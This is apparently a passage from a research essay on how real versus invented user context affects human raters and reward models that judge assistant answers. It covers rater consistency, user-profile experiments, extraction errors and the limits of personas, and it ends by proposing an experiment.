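Ten of the 87 participants judged 75 comparisons again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 78%.

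Raters who know everything about a user therefore still can't match all of her choices. Suppose a user has a steady preference but picks the other answer 20% of the time, because she is tired or notices something different. Her two choices will match if both follow her preference or both depart from it:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Raters in the study repeated their own choices 68% of the time. That rate isn't a ceiling on how well a judge can do, because a judge who knew a rater's steady preference would match 80% of her choices. The researchers describe their reward model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 74% repeat rate for strong preferences. By the same reasoning, a perfect judge could reach about 85% on those comparisons, so the model has more room to improve than the 74% rate suggests.

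### Evidence from real histories

In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a control that Malaviya and colleagues' experiment lacked. They built 1,000 test requests from the logs of a widely used Chinese assistant and attached a short profile of each user, covering traits such as age, schooling, region and how often they used AI. Seven assistants answered each request with and without the profile, and a reward model trained on real users' behaviour compared the two answers.

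When the reward model didn't see the user's profile, it preferred the answer written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. When it saw the true profile, this fell to 54.8%. With a scrambled profile, the shift was 57% smaller, so more than half of the effect came from matching the answer to the right user, and the rest came from having any profile at all. If Malaviya and colleagues' raters responded the same way, part of their rise in agreement would have occurred even with somebody else's context.

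Hong and colleagues also tested whether user profiles help a reward model predict which answer a user preferred. They collected 800 pairs of answers from the logs. In some, the user had picked one of the two. In others, the user had asked for a new answer, and the researchers assumed the new one was better. The profile raised the model's accuracy from 77% to 82%. Accuracy rose most, from 62% to 76%, on pairs that differed in how well the style suited the user. It did not improve on pairs that differed in whether the assistant had understood the user's situation or need.

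This seems to conflict with the finding that context moves raters away from style, but the two kinds of context differ. A profile describes the user, which helps raters predict the tone and length that person likes. Malaviya and colleagues' lists also include what the user wants from the answer, such as how many people the pie must serve. Telling raters who is asking may therefore do less to move them away from style than telling them what the person needs.

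Ten annotators who saw only the conversations, without user profiles, matched the users' choices 83% of the time, slightly better than the reward model did with a profile. The researchers had kept only pairs that people had verified, which may have made the task easier. Still, a careful reader can often infer from the conversation what a profile would have added.

Context drawn from real conversations can also be wrong. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model extract facts about users from real conversations and from the artificial ones that researchers often use instead. The share of facts that people judged doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations. The model took a single translation request as evidence that a user was learning French, and a fictional cover letter as evidence that a user had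 worked in marketing for five years.

Raters who are given facts about the user may agree with one another about a fictional person. In one study, even when the facts were relevant, people judged personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges gave the personalised answers inflated scores. The human judges were hired annotators, so actual users might have judged the answers differently.

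### What invented context leaves out

Invented context probably overstates how much context helps. GPT-4o's answers were always consistent and, by design, relevant, unlike the memories and extracted facts in the studies of real users. Invented context also can't show which of several plausible users sent the request. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) had language models describe a person who would prefer each answer in a pair, and the descriptions were as valid for the losing answers as for the winning ones. Adding a description often turned a judge's clear preference into a tie. A developer who invents the user can therefore influence the judge's verdict.

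A detailed description may not fix this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared survey answers from simulated people with those of the real people behind them. The simulations matched what one would expect from a person of that description, but only weakly matched the individuals. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) found that one person's behaviour varies more between situations than people vary from one another. They argue that no fixed description, however detailed, can capture this. The physics student, for example, may want the technical explanation when she revises and the plain one when she helps her younger brother.

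This is a reason to collect context about each request, such as what the answer is for, instead of a permanent profile of the user. Malaviya and colleagues' follow-up questions cover purpose, length and audience, so the format suits the problem even if a model supplies the answers.

### Testing real context against invented context

An experiment could replace the invented answers with real ones. Volunteers would send their own requests to an assistant and answer a few follow-up questions before seeing any replies, so they couldn't adjust the context to fit their choice. They would then choose between two replies and repeat the choice a few days later.

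Outsiders would judge the same pairs, and the researchers would assign them at random to one of five groups:

- The first group would see only the request.
- The second would see the request and the user's real answers to the follow-up questions.
- The third would see answers that a model had invented.
- The fourth would see another user's answers.
- The fifth would see only the request, but would complete a general checklist about accuracy and relevance before choosing.

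The main measure should be how often outsiders match the user's choice, rather than how often they agree with one another. If the second group did better than the fourth, the gain would come from knowing this particular user. If the third group did as well as the second, developers could safely use invented context. If raters in the fifth group agreed with one another as often as those in the second, the checklist would explain much of the rise in agreement that Malaviya and colleagues found.

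If outsiders matched the user 65% of the time without context and 75% of the time with it, the researchers would need about 330 judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should recruit volunteers with a wide range of incomes, ages and countries to rate the replies written without context. Those ratings would show whom default answers suit, without relying on an LLM judge.
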